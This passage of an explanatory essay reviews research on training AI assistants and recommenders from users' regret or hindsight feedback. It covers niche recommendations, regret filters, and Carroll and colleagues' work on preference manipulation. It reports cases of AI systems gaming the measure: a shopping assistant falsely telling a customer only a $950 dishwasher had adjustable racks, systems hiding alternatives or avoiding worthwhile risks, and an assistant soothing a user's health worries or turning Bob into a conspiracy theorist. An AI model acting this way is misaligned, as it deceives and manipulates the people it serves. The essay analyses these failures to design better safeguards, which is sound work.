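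The regret rate appears to be per buyer, so a chatbot could lower it by discouraging hesitant customers from buying. That can't explain the whole improvement, because people who buy nothing add zero to true utility, and the average rose well above zero. This regret is also fairly good evidence against the chatbot. Bad luck played little part, because whether the product had the required feature was a fixed fact available to the chatbot.

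The study had 200 participants but only ten shopping scenarios, which makes the result less certain because the comparison rests on ten sets of prepared answers from each model. Participants didn't spend their own money, and returns were free. In a separate check, the simulated evaluator agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios tested, but so small a sample is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%. The trained models are small by current standards, and a stronger assistant might find subtler ways to mislead people.

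In a later simulation from *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent asked several shopping platforms for products and ranked their offers for its user. A third of the offers came from platforms that described their products in confident, selectively positive language, and these offers took 73–78% of the top positions. When the agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the user's feedback after buying, their share fell to 36–41%, close to the third they would get if exaggeration made no difference.

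Hong and colleagues changed how an agent ranks offers but did not retrain the assistants that write them, so the study is not a replication. The customers were also simulated, with language models writing their feedback. Still, the study suggests that a shop that can't retrain its assistant could use hindsight by keeping a record of which claims customers later found to be false.

### Raising a benefit that the system never measures

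The methods so far all need some evidence of what users thought. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) argues that a recommender can serve people better without measuring the benefit, by changing the mix of items it shows.

In the model, each visit offers two items. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users and −1 to everyone else. If p is 1%, for example, the niche item is worth 99 to each user in that share. Doing something else is worth zero. Each value also has a random part that changes from visit to visit, and the user picks whichever option is worth most at that moment.

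If both items are popular, the chance that the user picks one of them and her average utility are

engagement = 2e/(1 + 2e) ≈ 84.5%

utility = ln(1 + 2e) ≈ 1.86.

Replacing one of them with a niche item changes these figures, for someone who dislikes it, to

engagement = (e + e⁻¹)/(1 + e + e⁻¹) ≈ 75.5%

utility = ln(1 + e + e⁻¹) ≈ 1.41.

When fans are very rare, almost everyone is in this position, so engagement falls by 10.6%. But the fans gain so much that they add about 1 to the average utility of all users. The average becomes 2.41, 29% higher than before.

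The system can avoid repeatedly annoying everyone else by starting with one item of each type, tracking what the user picks, and returning to two popular items once she seems unlikely to be a fan. The more weight the platform gives future visits, the less it loses from this short trial. In the table, a discount factor of 0 means that only the first visit counts, while values near 1 give later visits almost as much weight as the first.

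| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Engagement barely reflects the benefit because a fan's favourite discovery and a mildly amusing clip each count as one choice. A fan already chose something on 84.5% of visits, so even a perfect recommendation could raise her engagement by only 15.5 percentage points.

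The size of the gain depends on a few users valuing the niche item very highly. If 10% of users valued it at 9, the same formulas would give a gain of about 38%, even if the system knew from the start who those users were and gave everyone else two popular items. If 25% valued it at 3, the gain would be about 18%. Besbes and colleagues also simulated platforms that didn't know how users' tastes varied, and again found that showing only popular items could greatly reduce users' utility while adding very little engagement.

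A regret survey could miss this loss, just as it would miss the phone customers who never saw the cheaper plan. Penalising predicted regret might make the loss worse, since most people who choose a niche item by chance will wish they hadn't.

### Withholding recommendations that people may regret

The travel recommender that Uğurel and Yabe propose takes the opposite approach and suggests an outing only if the traveller is unlikely to lose much by accepting. If Uᵢₖ is the value of outing k to traveller i after travel costs, the regret from suggesting k is

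Rᵢₖ = max over all outings j of Uᵢⱼ − Uᵢₖ.

The system estimates the average of this quantity for each outing and drops any outing whose estimate exceeds a limit ε. It ranks the remaining outings as usual. If none remain, it makes no suggestion and the traveller chooses for herself.

They tested this on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days. The figures below are for the last day.

| System | Average utility per trip | Suggestions withheld | Travellers worse off than on their own |
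|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 100% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 33% | 39.7% |
| With regret limit | 0.242 | 45% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 41% | 27.8% |

The regret limit closes about 53% of the gap between the ordinary recommender and the one with perfect knowledge, although the paper reports roughly two-thirds. That is still a large improvement, at least in simulation, for a filter that leaves the rest of the recommender unchanged.

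The best limit, at the 95th percentile of expected regret, removed only the worst suggestions. Tighter limits, at the 50th to 70th percentiles, lowered average utility because travellers lost good suggestions and relied on their own choices instead. A limit tight enough to block every suggestion would eliminate regret about recommendations but return average utility to 0.052.

### Lowering the regret figure without serving people

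That filter shows how a system can keep regret low by avoiding worthwhile risks. The system could also make reversals harder or hide better alternatives without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever lowers measured regret.

Suppose two sellers offer the same lamp, and one of them makes returns so troublesome that nobody sends it back. A marketplace that favours sellers with fewer predicted returns will rank that seller first. To guard against this, the marketplace can run the free-collection test suggested earlier with a random sample of each seller's customers, and rank sellers on those returns. It has to pay for the collections, and the test will still miss customers who never notice a problem.

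Hiding alternatives was a problem even with hindsight feedback. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the assistant told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it and overpaid by $180. Hindsight would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, so as far as she knew, she had no reason to regret the purchase.

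The researchers also trained a model with a method called oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator sees the full information, and satisfaction then followed true utility more closely. A shop could do something similar with the test suggested for phone plans, by showing a random group of customers everything that was on sale. This is easy if the shop sells three dishwashers, but if it sells ten thousand, somebody has to choose which alternatives to show. If the same recommender chooses them, it may leave out the same bargains as before.

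It is harder to detect when an app avoids worthwhile risks, because users don't complain about places it never mentioned. Suppose an app can suggest a quiet café that 2% of people regret visiting or an experimental theatre that 30% regret and the rest love. An app that minimises regret will always suggest the café. The company can guard against this by also counting choices that people stand by, asking how much they gained, and reserving a small share of suggestions for uncertain options. However, rare benefits take a lot of data to measure. If 1% of users would love a niche item, a random survey of 1,000 people shown it would include only about ten of them, and the other 990 would have received an unwanted suggestion.

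### Changing what people later approve of

The system can also lower regret by changing the person who reports it. Hindsight feedback doesn't prevent this, because the theory behind it assumes that the customer's preferences, θ, stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that it is easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her. She ends up eating fast food and is sincerely satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this when she gave the instruction.

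Carroll and colleagues represent this with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind θₜ, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, which may change at every step. Whoever designs the system has to choose which state of mind does the judging:

- Initial reward judges every step by θ₀, the person's state of mind at the start.
- Real-time reward judges each step by her state of mind at that step.
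- Final reward judges every step, including the earliest, by her state of mind at the end.

A regret survey comes closest to final reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. In his original state of mind, each exposure is worth −100 to him. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, each is worth +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, the totals are:

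| Exposures | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Under final reward, even a single exposure is worthwhile, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Real-time reward makes it worthwhile from the third exposure. Surveying Bob again every month and retraining the system wouldn't help, because he would keep asking for more.

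Initial reward protects Bob, but it can also hold people to views they would have outgrown. If a user of a therapy chatbot initially endorses unhealthy habits of thought, an assistant that serves those first preferences may keep encouraging those habits. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that judges everything by his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and to continue even after he came to dislike it.

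A system trained to look only one step ahead avoids some of these problems, because it can't learn manipulation that takes many steps. But it is still rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and erodes users' trust in the platform only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

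A company can at least check whether its assistant changes people's standards. It could withhold the assistant from a random group for three months, then ask users and non-users to judge the advice in the same ten conversations. If 70% of users approve of the advice and only 30% of non-users do, using the assistant has probably changed what people approve of. But the change may be an improvement. A good writing tutor also changes pupils' standards, and people who haven't been taught are poor judges of the new standards. The company should therefore check whether the assistant's claims were true, and ask people before they start using it which changes in themselves they would welcome.

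Carroll and colleagues propose the stricter safeguard of using a system only if every state of mind the person might end up in would judge its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This rule allows influence that the earlier and later selves both welcome, such as teaching someone a language she wants to learn. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone. The rule would also stop the therapy chatbot from challenging its user's unhealthy thoughts if he objects at the start, even if he would later be grateful.
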